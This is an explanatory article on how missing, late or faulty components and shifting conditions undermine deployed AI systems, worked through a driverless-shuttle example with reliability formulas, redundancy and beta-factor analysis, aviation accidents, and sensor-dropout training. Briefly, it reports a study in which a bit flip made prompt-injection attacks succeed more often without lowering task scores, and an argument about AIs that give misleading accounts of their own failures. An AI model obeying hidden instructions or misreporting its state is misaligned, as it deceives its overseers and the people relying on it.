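# Effects of component availability and changing situations on the safety of AI systems in deployment

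## What component availability and changing situations mean

An AI system in deployment (in real use) depends on a model, sensors, computing hardware, networks, data feeds and often people. It also depends on conditions staying roughly like those its developers prepared it for. *Component availability* is the share of the time that a part the system needs is working and delivering usable output on time. A *changing situation* is a departure from the conditions the developers had in mind. Low availability or a changing situation can make a system unsafe even after it has passed every test, and the two tend to occur together.

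Suppose a driverless shuttle runs between a railway station and a hospital, and fog settles on the route. The forward camera still sends thirty frames a second, but they are nearly uniform grey, so the software detects fewer pedestrians. The fog also changes the traffic, as drivers creep along in bunches with their hazard lights on and people on foot cross wherever they hear a gap. The shuttle's engineers tested it with the camera disabled on a clear day, and it coped by relying on its radar, which detects cars much better than people. They also tested it in unusual traffic with every sensor clean, but they never tested it in unusual traffic with the camera disabled.

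### Four ways to lose a component

A component here is anything whose output the system needs to do its job, such as the camera, the graphics processor, the mobile network, the map, or the person in a control room who takes the shuttle's calls. The boundary between component and environment is partly a matter of choice. A positioning satellite, for example, could be counted as part of the shuttle or part of its environment. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) recommends drawing the boundary in several places and repeating the analysis each time.

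Parts that the manufacturer does not own are easy to forget. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to list the functions outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, along with the sensors and control units on board. An amendment on automated valet parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), also requires any outside information the parking feature relies on to stay available for as long as the feature is running.

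A component can be unavailable in four ways:

- It can be absent. The cable breaks and nothing arrives.
- It can be late. A pedestrian's position that is correct but half a second old is of limited use to a vehicle that has moved seven metres since (at 50 km/h).
- It can be degraded, like the camera in the fog.
- It can deliver plausible but wrong values. A thermometer sticks at 21 degrees, and 21 degrees is a perfectly reasonable temperature.

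The computing services behind today's language models are often unavailable or late. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) reviewed all 156 high-severity incidents on a large Microsoft model-serving platform between April and June 2025. About 60% were caused by the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it. About 40% of those were timeouts, so late answers made up roughly a quarter of all incidents. In about 74% of incidents, requests ended in a generic server error, which Ranganathan and colleagues attribute to gaps in monitoring that let the platform keep sending requests to engines that could not serve them.

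*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 failures that users of open-source language models reported, also found that the main reliability problems lay in the environment, configuration and deployment rather than in the models themselves. But both counts probably understate how often models produce plausible but wrong output, because someone has to notice a failure before recording it.

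That is also why wrong values, which prompt no one to respond, are usually the most dangerous of the four. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and left the operators more confused. Williams and Yampolskiy argue from this that an AI that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives misleading details. Their argument is about systems that explain their own failures, but it also applies to sensors.

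### Availability as a number

Reliability engineers compute a part's availability from two averages. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long the part runs before it fails, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it takes to return it to service.

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A camera that runs for an average of 1,000 hours before failing and takes one hour to fix has an availability of 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9%, so it is out for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the shuttle needs ten such parts at the same time, and they fail independently, all ten are working for 0.999^10 = 99.0% of the year, and at least one is out for about 87 hours.

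The figure doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A part that drops out once an hour for 3.6 seconds also scores 99.9%. This would hardly affect an office assistant, but a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 50 metres in that time. Repair time is counted only after someone notices the fault, so the stuck thermometer may score 100%. Because availability is an average over all hours, it also doesn't show which hours the part was missing.

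### Data drift, concept drift and the operational design domain

Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, separate two statistical kinds of change, while warning that the literature uses the terms inconsistently. Write *x* for a model's input and *y* for the correct output. The cases a model meets then follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

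*Data drift* is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, such as when the seasons change, the lighting differs, or fog makes every picture grey. *Concept drift* is a change in P(y | x), the relation between input and correct answer, whether or not the inputs also change. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a model that uses a distance sensor to work out how close a worker may safely stand to a machine. If someone speeds the machine up, the sensor readings look the same as before, but the old safe distance is too short. On the shuttle's route, flashing hazard lights used to mean a parked van, but this morning they mean a moving car. Both kinds of drift are forms of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model meets in use and the data its developers trained and tested it on.

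The *operational design domain* (ODD) is a written boundary that specifies the places, weather, times of day, speeds and users for which the makers designed the system. Leaving the ODD does not always coincide with drift. A shuttle that crosses the edge of its district onto an identical street has left its ODD without any drift. It can also meet unfamiliar data well inside its ODD, such as a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume on its usual route.

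It is also not always clear whether a component has gone wrong or the situation has changed, because both reach the model only as a change in its input. Steimers and Schneider count a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage as an example of data drift, even though the change is in a component. A brief positioning error can also make a car appear to have left its operational design domain (ODD) when it is still inside. The European Commission lets a valet-parking trip continue in that case once a later reading confirms that the car is inside.

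### Why a learned model gives no warning

Ordinary software also gets missing and strange inputs, but its failures tend to be easier to notice. A program will often stop with an error when a number it needs is missing, and a programmer who expects this writes code to handle it. A learned model has no such code, and it computes an output from any array of numbers of the right size. A black camera frame is a valid array of zeros, so the model still produces an output from it.

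An image classifier typically ends with a step called softmax, which converts a raw score z for each class into a share:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The shares are always positive and add up to one. If the classes are "pedestrian", "cyclist", "vehicle" and "empty road", a black frame still produces four shares, quite possibly with 97% for "empty road". There is no fifth share for "the camera is broken" unless someone built one in, and no error message appears.

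The model's confidence does not solve this problem. Steimers and Schneider note that an input's distance from the classifier's decision boundary indicates reliability only where training data are plentiful. Where data are sparse, the boundary's position is more or less an accident of training, so the distance is uninformative. They attribute part of the problem to how developers specify such systems. In classical development a team implements a specification, but in machine learning the dataset serves as the specification, so anything missing from the data is also missing from the specification.

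The contrast between ordinary programs and learned models has limits. Many ordinary programs pass bad values along without raising an error, and engineers can wrap a learned model in ordinary code that rejects black frames. But someone has to anticipate black frames, and then grey ones, and it is not obvious where to set the threshold for rejecting a grey frame.

### When the component and the situation fail together

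Crossing the two kinds of trouble gives four combinations:

| | Familiar situation | Unfamiliar situation |
|---|---|---|
| Components working | Clear day, usual route, normal traffic | Clear day, and a police officer waves traffic through a red light |
| Component lost | Clear day, usual route, and the camera cable fails | Fog blinds the camera and changes how people drive and walk |

The broken cable is a matter for *functional safety*, the engineering discipline concerned with harm from parts that malfunction. The police officer comes under what the European Commission calls *operational safety*, where every part works as designed but the design does not suit the situation. Much of the car industry calls this "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Fog fits neither category very well. The Commission lists it as an operational disturbance without any system fault, and the camera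 is indeed not faulty, but the shuttle still cannot use it.

Fog also affects how often the two problems coincide. Suppose the camera is unusable for 0.1% of the year and the traffic is unfamiliar for 1% of it. If the two are unrelated, they coincide for 0.001% of the year, or about five minutes. If fog causes every camera outage and all the unfamiliar traffic, they coincide for the full 8.8 hours of outages, a hundred times as long. An engineer who multiplied the two percentages would dismiss a real *hazard*, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions.

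### How two lists of AI risks treat the matter

Steimers and Schneider, who work on occupational safety in Germany, sort the sources of AI risk into two blocks. The ethical block covers fairness, privacy and the degree of automation. The other, on reliability and robustness, covers the complexity of the task and environment, transparency, security, system hardware and technological maturity. They compiled the list largely from the research literature and added hardware only after checking the list against fatal accidents and finding that some stemmed from weak hardware.

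Steimers and Schneider's hardware entry covers random failures (a short circuit, or a memory cell that radiation flips), *common-cause failures*, in which one event such as heat disables several parts, and systematic failures, such as a mistake in moving a trained model onto a small embedded chip. Most of this applies to any computer, but AI moves more data and does more calculations, which gives a fault more chances to do damage. However, neural networks contain a lot of redundant computation, which seems to make some flipped bits harmless, though Steimers and Schneider doubt that anyone can reliably predict how many. For models that run in the cloud, they add network faults, including lost, delayed or corrupted messages and masquerading, where a false message passes for a genuine one.

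They argue that nobody can fully describe a complex environment, so the specification stays vague and the system will sometimes operate outside its limits. They suggest narrowing the problem where possible. For example, a robot arm that must never grab a person could grip only items from a short list of workpieces, which engineers can specify completely, instead of trying to recognise every possible human.

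*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) arranges 24 "AI hazards", meaning root causes of risk, along five stages of a system's life: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. The list covers changing situations thoroughly. It includes an inadequate description of the ODD from scoping onwards, unreliability in rare cases at modelling, unexpected operational data at deployment, and both kinds of drift at monitoring. It covers component availability less well. The one hardware entry is about choosing machines with enough computing power, and none of the 24 is about a sensor or network link that stops working in service. This is because the paper defines the "AI system" as software and treats hardware as part of a wider "AI application".

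Schnitzer and colleagues drew up the list with one industrial project in mind, a neural network that detects dangerous ground faults in power grids from voltage and current readings. A grid in another climate produces different readings, so they propose retraining on local data and comparing live data with the training data at fixed intervals. The comparison would catch data drift but not pure concept drift, which leaves the inputs unchanged and can be detected only by checking the network's answers. They tried out the framework in four hours of interviews with the project's experts, which illustrates the method without really testing it.

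### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

A system's *fallback* is what it does when it can no longer carry out its task as designed. For vehicles, Connected Automated Driving's *Driving automation fallback* (2025) gives two triggers, leaving the operational design domain (ODD) or a failure that affects driving, so an unfamiliar road and a failed sensor both call for fallback. BSI, the British standards body, adds a third trigger, a human driver who ignores a request to take over and is therefore another unavailable component. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system may have one without the other.

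An automated vehicle's fallback should end in a *minimal risk condition*, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The word "minimal" can overstate how safe that state is, because the risk depends on where the vehicle stops. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) lists possible stopping places that include an active traffic lane, a wide shoulder and the front of a hospital emergency department. UN drafters seem to have had similar doubts about the term. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre", in one table of the draft UN rules on automated driving, with wording about a "mitigated" risk condition. A UN forum approved those rules in June, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global rules for fully autonomous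 driving. Under the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, they count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

Engineers take four broad approaches to keeping a system safe when components become unavailable or situations change. Some would duplicate components so that a spare can take over (redundancy), and some would train the model to cope with whatever inputs remain. A more cautious group would limit where the system operates and have it switch to a fallback, such as stopping, when it reaches those limits. Others distrust any single remedy and would analyse the whole system, including the people involved, from design to retirement, with methods such as STPA (system-theoretic process analysis). Most deployed systems combine all four, so engineers mainly disagree about which to rely on when the approaches conflict or are no longer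 enough. The choice depends on whether an AI system can detect that its own sensors have degraded, whether stopping is safe when many vehicles stop at once, whether anyone can foresee unfamiliar situations, and whether methods developed for vehicles and machinery work for general-purpose models and software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as search or code.

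## Keeping components available through redundancy

Functional-safety engineers dealt with component failures long before vehicles used learned models, and their advice has hardly changed. If losing a component could hurt someone, they recommend installing a second one, monitoring both continuously, and designing the system to keep performing the function if either fails. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists redundancy among the basic tools of safety-critical design.

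The best argument for redundancy is that it works even against causes of failure that nobody anticipated. A second camera helps whether the first fails from a cracked solder joint or a chewed cable, and engineers don't need to predict which. They can also estimate in advance how much a spare will help and then compare the estimate with service records, which most safety measures for AI don't allow.

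### Series, parallel and voting

Parts that a system needs all at once are *in series*, and their availabilities multiply. That is how ten parts at 99.9% each left the shuttle with something missing for 87 hours a year. Parts are *in parallel* when any one of them is enough. The function then stops only when all of them are out together, so here the unavailabilities multiply. With n independent parts, each out for a share q of the time:

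unavailability = q^n

One camera with q = 0.001 is out for 8.8 hours a year. Two independent cameras are out together for 0.001² = 0.000001 of the year, or 32 seconds. If the engineers duplicate all ten parts, the yearly total falls from 87 hours to about five minutes.

This assumes that the system can tell which copy has failed. A dead camera is easy to spot, but a stuck thermometer is not. If one thermometer reads 21 degrees and its twin reads 35, the software can work out that one of them is wrong but not which. A third thermometer allows a vote, and the software goes with the two that agree (or, for readings that always differ slightly, takes the middle one). A two-out-of-three vote fails when at least two of the three parts fail:

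unavailability = 3q² − 2q³

For q = 0.001 this is about 0.000003, three times the figure for a simple pair. The extra part therefore adds no protection against plain loss, but it does protect against a single wrong value, which a pair can only detect. The voter is in series with everything else, so engineers try to keep it simple enough to test completely.

A vote also gives the wrong result if most of the parts are faulty. Two thermometers stuck at 21 degrees will outvote a third that correctly reads 35.

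### Shared causes and the beta factor

All this multiplication rests on independence, and two cameras on one shuttle are not very independent. They share a windscreen, a power supply, a software version and the weather. The usual correction is the *beta-factor model*, which *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology* (2024) describes as the most widely used model of common-cause failure. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that disable both parts at once:

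unavailability of a pair ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.001 and β = 5%, the probability that both cameras are down is 0.00005 from shared failures and 0.0000009 from independent ones. The total is about 0.00005, roughly fifty times the 0.000001 it would be if all failures were independent. As a result, neither camera works for 27 minutes a year instead of 32 seconds.

A pair is still about twenty times better than a single camera, which is why engineers keep fitting pairs. But a third identical camera would barely change the result, because it shrinks only the independent term, and that term is already tiny. Once a part has one spare, the way to improve is to reduce β. (The model is crude here, since it treats every shared cause as hitting every copy. The alternative alpha-factor model gives separate shares to events that disable two copies, three copies and so on.)

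β is harder to estimate than to use. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, engineers score a design on factors such as physical separation and diversity, and the scores lead to a β of roughly 1% to 10% for sensors. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) derives beta factors for the Norwegian petroleum industry from operating experience. The sensors on driverless vehicles have a much shorter record, so a β of 5% for two cameras is closer to a judgement than a measurement. β also depends on the conditions. It may well be 5% on a clear day, but in fog it is close to 100%, and the second camera then adds almost no protection.

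Engineers reduce β through *diverse redundancy*, in which the copies work on different principles or come from different suppliers. Radar works in fog that blocks a camera's view, though it is a poor substitute for a camera in detecting pedestrians. Different sensors also disagree in normal operation, so someone has to decide which one the software should rely on. This problem is part of the dispute over camera-only driving.

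### Stopping safely or carrying on

A *fail-safe* system goes to a safe state when a fault occurs. A railway signal, for example, turns red when its power fails. Two channels are enough for this, because the system can stop whenever they disagree. The safe state depends on the machine. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* gives the example of a robot that works beside people. When its model's output is uncertain, the robot can request a human check, but it first has to move its arm to a harmless position.

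A *fail-operational* design keeps performing the function after the first fault. Aircraft need this because they cannot stop in the air. It usually takes three channels, or two that can each detect their own faults, and it therefore costs more. (The EU AI Act mentions both backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make high-risk systems robust.)

A driverless shuttle falls between a signal and an aircraft because it can stop, but it needs brakes, steering and some perception of its surroundings to stop safely. After the first fault, those functions have to keep working until the shuttle reaches a minimal risk condition. Until then the shuttle is in *degraded operation*, running with a part that is missing, late or delivering poorer output than the design assumes.

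How much redundancy a function needs also depends on how soon a fault leads to harm. Car engineers call the time between the fault and the harm the *fault-tolerant time interval*. The system has to detect the fault and finish reacting to it before this interval ends.

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 50 km/h and its only working camera fails just as a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 19.3 metres to stop. It covers the remaining 10.7 metres in 0.77 seconds, so it must start braking within that time. The software might wait for three missing frames (0.1 seconds) before treating the camera as failed, then take another 0.3 seconds to switch to a spare and find the pedestrian, which is just about acceptable. A spare that needs two seconds to start up would be too late, however high its availability. At 30 km/h, the margin grows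 to 2.8 seconds and the same spare would be in time.

### Processors that stop or run late

Computing hardware can fail in most of the ways a sensor can, and the simplest is to stop working. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed 1,168 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models) in an American research computer for 855 days. Each node, a machine holding several GPUs, was available 99.5% of the time, an average of about seven minutes of downtime a day. But after one fault in a GPU's control processor, the operators had to drain the node of work and reboot it, which took 23 hours.

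Such machines already use redundancy in the links between GPUs, which check each message and resend it if it arrives damaged. Cui and colleagues credit this for the 34% of link errors that jobs survived. They estimate that operators would need 5% to 20% more hardware than a large job itself uses. But the computer also had eight system-wide outages, caused by networks, file systems, maintenance and, once, a tornado that disturbed the power supply. None came from a GPU error, and a spare node in the same building would have gone down too.

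Late results are harder to notice than a dead processor. A perception program that receives ten frames a second has 100 milliseconds to process each. Most processors slow their clocks when they get hot, so a calculation that takes 70 milliseconds in spring may take 120 on a summer afternoon and miss every deadline. A second processor in the same hot box will probably be late too. Crowded scenes can also cause delays, because many programs take longer to track forty pedestrians than four, and up-to-date positions matter most in those scenes.

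Overload on a shared computer gets worse much faster than the load itself. In the simplest textbook queue, where requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average response time is:

response time = S / (1 − ρ)

Here S is the average time to process one request and ρ is the share of the time the computer is busy. If S is 20 milliseconds, a request takes 40 milliseconds on average, including waiting, when the computer is busy half the time, 100 milliseconds when it is busy 80% of the time, and 400 milliseconds at 95%. A backup computer that normally shares the work may therefore be too slow when it has to do all of it. For example, if two computers are each busy 48% of the time and one fails, the other will be busy 96% of the time.

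*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) measures how missing and late camera frames affect driving. The driving software runs on a real embedded computer while a simulator supplies the road and the camera images. Frames that arrive too late for the perception model count as lost. With 1% of frames lost, the vehicle overtook successfully in 97% of runs, but with 10% lost it succeeded in only 55%. Following another vehicle was much less sensitive, with a 94% success rate even with 10% of frames lost. The software was a research system, so commercial vehicles may do better or worse. Still, the effect of lost frames differed so much between the two manoeuvres that a requirement such as "90% of frames" is of little use unless it specifies the manoeuvre.

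The standard defence against a processor that hangs is a *watchdog*, a separate timer that triggers a reset or a switch to the backup if it doesn't receive a signal at fixed intervals. It works well for programs that have stopped, but less well for hardware that has become slow. *GUARD*, which describes a monitoring system for large training clusters, notes that the usual health checks look for wrong results and often miss slow machines. *Holmes*, based on measurements over tens of thousands of GPUs, reports that some training steps took more than twice the normal time without any error message, and that more time was lost to these steps overall than to outright failures.

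### Processors that miscalculate

A processor can also keep running on time but produce wrong numbers. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*. Error-correcting codes (ECC) partly protect memory chips by storing extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. Arithmetic circuits usually have less protection.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the detailed circuit design of a data-centre GPU. They held one signal at a time at 0 or 1, ran 63 small test programs and compared the results with a healthy chip's. This took more than three million simulator hours. Of about 600 million corrupted values, only 1.01% were infinities or "not a number" codes, which software checks typically look for. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers.

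In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such devices, partly because many miscalculated only for particular operations and input values. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the cases, while 40% appeared after about a year of service. The defective GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as those of healthy GPUs, so they could be found only by checking their results.

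Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a continuous check over 35 million GPU-hours, also at ByteDance. They found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three had caused a visible failure. The manufacturer's tests identified two of eight faulty machines, but all eight had passed a screening before they entered service, so this was a hard sample for the tests. One faulty GPU passed every test after a reboot and then failed again a month later.

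These incidents are rare for any one chip. Eighteen incidents in 35 million hours is one every 1.9 million hours, or about 220 years of continuous running. At the same rate, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each with one such chip running ten hours a day, would have an incident roughly every 19 days. Vehicle chips and workloads differ from those in a training cluster, so this gives only a sense of scale.

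Most corrupted calculations do little damage. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in a single randomly chosen weight of a language model, because ECC would have repaired a single flip. They ran the model on tasks and compared more than 4,300 of these runs with over 2,400 clean ones. On a test of smart-home commands, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. But one fault made attacks that hide instructions in the model's input succeed 43% of the time instead of 31%, while the model's score on ordinary tasks rose slightly, so an operator who watched only task performance would have missed the problem.

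*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) paired 15 machines that had failed production tests with healthy ones and trained identical models on both. The errors in any one training step were usually small, at worst about 5% of the size of the correct update. But on some machines they led to sudden jumps during fine-tuning that ruined the model.

The direct remedy is to compute everything twice and compare, or three times and vote. Tung and colleagues put the cost at two and three times the original computation, which few operators of large models will pay. Cheaper checks exist for some operations. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and if C = AB, then for a column of ones, written **1**:

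C**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of the result, C, and the right side computes the same sums from the inputs alone. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check requires less than a thousandth as much arithmetic as the multiplication. Lei and colleagues used a version that separates real faults from rounding errors, and repeated suspicious calculations while the GPUs were idle. They also compared the results of work that training already performs twice. Together, these measures slowed training by 0.86%.

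When a check fails, a vehicle in traffic needs a second result ready almost at once, because it can't go back to an earlier saved copy as a training run can. It may not need a second result from every component. When Yuan and Kurdahi flipped bits in the driving software, faults in the control program did the most harm and faults in perception the least. That suggests duplicating the control program first, which is also easier because it is usually far smaller than the perception network. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found similar differences within language models. They suggest generating the first piece of the answer twice and comparing the two, because faults did the most damage while the model was reading the prompt and producing that piece.

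### Finding the weak points

Engineers mainly use two methods to decide what to duplicate. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts. The team lists every part, every way it could fail and what would follow. A few rows for the shuttle might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect on the shuttle | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Cable breaks | No images, radar only | Frames stop arriving |
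| Camera | Fog greys the image | Fewer pedestrians detected | Possibly never |
| Processor | Overheats and slows down | Positions arrive late | Watchdog, if the delay is long enough |
| Processor | Miscalculates | Plausible but wrong positions | Only by checking results |

Teams often score each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then rank the faults by the product of the three scores. This ranking can mislead, because a fatal but rare fault (10 × 2 × 3) gets the same 60 points as a frequent nuisance (3 × 5 × 4). The detection score is often more useful than the product, because a fault that nobody notices can't trigger a switch to the spare.

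FMEA normally analyzes one failure at a time. A *fault tree* covers combinations of failures by working backwards from the accident. An AND gate joins events that must happen together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An OR gate joins events that are each sufficient, and their probabilities roughly add up if they are small.

Say the shuttle fails to detect pedestrians if both cameras fail separately, or a shared cause disables them, or the only processor is out. With the earlier camera figures and a processor that is unavailable for 0.0001 of the time:

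0.0000009 + 0.00005 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.00015

Two-thirds of the risk comes from the processor. A team that spent its budget on a third camera would reduce only the smallest of the three terms. The tree also shows each *single point of failure* as an event that leads to the accident without passing through an AND gate. But someone still has to think of the shared cause and add it to the tree. If the team forgets fog, the total drops to 0.0001, and nothing in the calculation reveals the omission.

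### Two aviation cases

Aviation relies on redundancy more than almost any other industry, and two well-known cases show how it can fail. Neither involved a learned model.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. According to the final report of the French investigation bureau BEA (2012), ice crystals probably blocked its three airspeed probes at the same time, and the speed readings were unreliable for about a minute. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Because the three probes were identical, the fraction of ice-crystal failures that would affect all of them together (β) was nearly 1. The software detected the inconsistent readings, but the remaining backup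 was the crew, who had little preparation for losing airspeed readings at high altitude.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured how steeply the aircraft was pitched into the airflow, but a control function called MCAS used only one at a time, so the second sensor did not serve as a backup. MCAS pushed the nose down when the sensor in use showed too steep an angle. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. MCAS acted on a false reading again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died.

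Indonesia's transport safety committee, in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, traced part of the problem to the hazard analysis. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly counteract an unwanted activation of MCAS, so it rated the hazard as "major", one of the milder categories. That rating did not require the more rigorous FMEA and fault-tree analysis, which might well have revealed that MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing's revised software uses a simple two-channel fail-safe design. It compares the two sensors the aircraft had always carried and keeps MCAS off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more.

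### When every part works

Critics object that redundancy does not help when every component works but the system cannot handle the situation. For example, if a police officer waves traffic through a red light, two working cameras will both record the officer and the light clearly. If the model misinterprets the scene, a second processor running the same model will make the same mistake.

The objection is especially strong for learned models. According to the National Academies, perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, however good the sensors. They mention a classifier meant to tell bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A second copy of that classifier would make the same mistakes, so for this kind of error β is 100%. A different model might do better, but one trained on the same photographs may have learned the same shortcut. Some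 functional-safety engineers accept much of this. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, acknowledges a gap between how developers build AI and the methods that conventional safety standards recommend, and calls for other kinds of safety argument to fill it.

Supporters of redundancy argue that the other remedies also need working components. A model that detects its own uncertainty can slow a shuttle only if the processor delivers the model's output in time and the brakes respond. The National Academies recommend that an uncertain system act more cautiously while it gathers more information, for example by approaching an unknown object slowly or turning up the headlights. This requires working sensors, preferably of more than one kind.

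Many unfamiliar situations also deprive the system of the use of a component, and diverse redundancy helps directly with that part of the problem. In fog, a radar gives the shuttle information that it could not infer from a grey image. Redundancy does not help the shuttle understand the police officer, because it already has all the information it needs but its model cannot interpret it. More hardware would at most help the shuttle stop safely once something else had established that it could not handle the situation.

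## Training models to work with missing inputs and less computing power

Spare parts can't correct a model that misinterprets its inputs, so many machine-learning researchers focus on training the model instead. Because hardware will fail and conditions will change in ways nobody anticipated, they train it to perform acceptably with whatever inputs and computing power remain.

A model trained to work with missing inputs can use whatever a half-working sensor still delivers, such as the clean half of a muddy lens, whereas a system that switches to a spare treats the sensor as either working or broken. The model can also change its behaviour to suit the sensors available. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) describes a robot whose active camera changed during a real-world run. The robot stopped, turned about 180 degrees until the new camera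 faced its target, and carried on. In tests where cameras failed mid-run, robots with two cameras succeeded 74% of the time and robots with four succeeded 92%, so extra cameras still helped.

### Training with randomly removed inputs

Many driverless vehicles combine cameras with lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. A *fusion model* turns both into a single list of detected objects. *Modality dropout*, also called sensor dropout, prepares such a model to lose either one. Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *ModDrop*, used it to recognise gestures, and Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, applied it to driving in a racing game. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, use a typical current recipe:

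1. Take a training example, consisting of camera images, lidar points and the correct list of objects.
2. Half the time, keep both inputs. A quarter of the time, replace the lidar points with an empty set, and a quarter of the time, replace the images with zeros.
3. Run the model and compare its output with the same correct list, whichever inputs it received.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the error, and go on to the next example.

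Training then minimises a weighted average of three errors:

L = 0.5 · L(camera, lidar) + 0.25 · L(camera, nothing) + 0.25 · L(nothing, lidar)

Ordinary training minimises only the first of these, so it never penalises a model for being useless without its lidar.

### Why a fusion model can do worse than a single sensor

Suppose a very simple model estimates the distance to a pedestrian as a weighted sum of the camera's estimate *c* and the lidar's estimate *l*:

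distance = a·c + b·l

A model can estimate distance by adding a times the camera reading to b times the lidar reading. The camera is typically wrong by 3 metres and the lidar by 0.1 metres. When both readings are available, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, which gives a ≈ 0.001 and b ≈ 0.999. If the lidar then fails and delivers zero, the model estimates that a pedestrian 30 metres away is only about 3 centimetres away. A camera-only model would have a = 1 and be wrong by about 3 metres.

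Large networks have a similar problem. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposes that a network trained jointly on several inputs relies mainly on the one it learns from fastest, and supports this with experiments on several datasets. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves that in a simplified network, neurons that one input activates early in training come to respond only to that input. In driving, the dominant input is usually lidar, because it measures positions directly. The camera part of the network then gets little useful training, and when the lidar fails, its empty signal also disrupts the layers that combine the two inputs.

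Dropout only partly fixes the toy model. If both sensors have negligible measurement error, the weights that minimise the three-part error are a = b = 0.6. The model then estimates the pedestrian's distance as 36 metres when both sensors work and 18 metres when only one does. No fixed pair of weights suits all three cases, so better designs combine the sensors differently depending on which readings arrive.

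### Experiments with a sensor removed

Most recent experiments use nuScenes, a set of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is averaged over ten classes of object, such as cars and pedestrians. A detector scores higher by finding more of the real objects and making fewer false detections.

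Zhang and colleagues removed one kind of sensor at a time from BEVFusion, a widely used fusion model:

| Model | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, ordinary training | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion, plain dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion, staged training and extra modules | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| Camera-only detector | – | 32.6 | – |

The ordinary model detected essentially nothing without its lidar, even though all six cameras were working. Plain dropout recovered some of this loss, but it lowered the score by more than ten points when the lidar and cameras were both present, and it made the model perform worse without the cameras.

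The staged version worked much better. Zhang and colleagues first trained a camera pathway on its own, then froze the sensor pathways while they trained the parts that combine them, using dropout, and finally trained everything together. They also added a *router*, a small network that sets how much weight each pathway gets. When they trained the same design all at once, it scored only 4.8 without lidar. The staged model also had to be trained with lidar missing. It scored 5.2 without lidar if training never removed the lidar, 22.1 if training removed it 10% of the time, and 32.8 at 25%.

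Even the best version only matched a camera-only detector when the lidar was gone. That is probably about as much as anyone should expect, since training can't restore the distances that the lidar would have measured. (Tesla's camera-only cars have no lidar to lose, but they have to work at this disadvantage all the time.)

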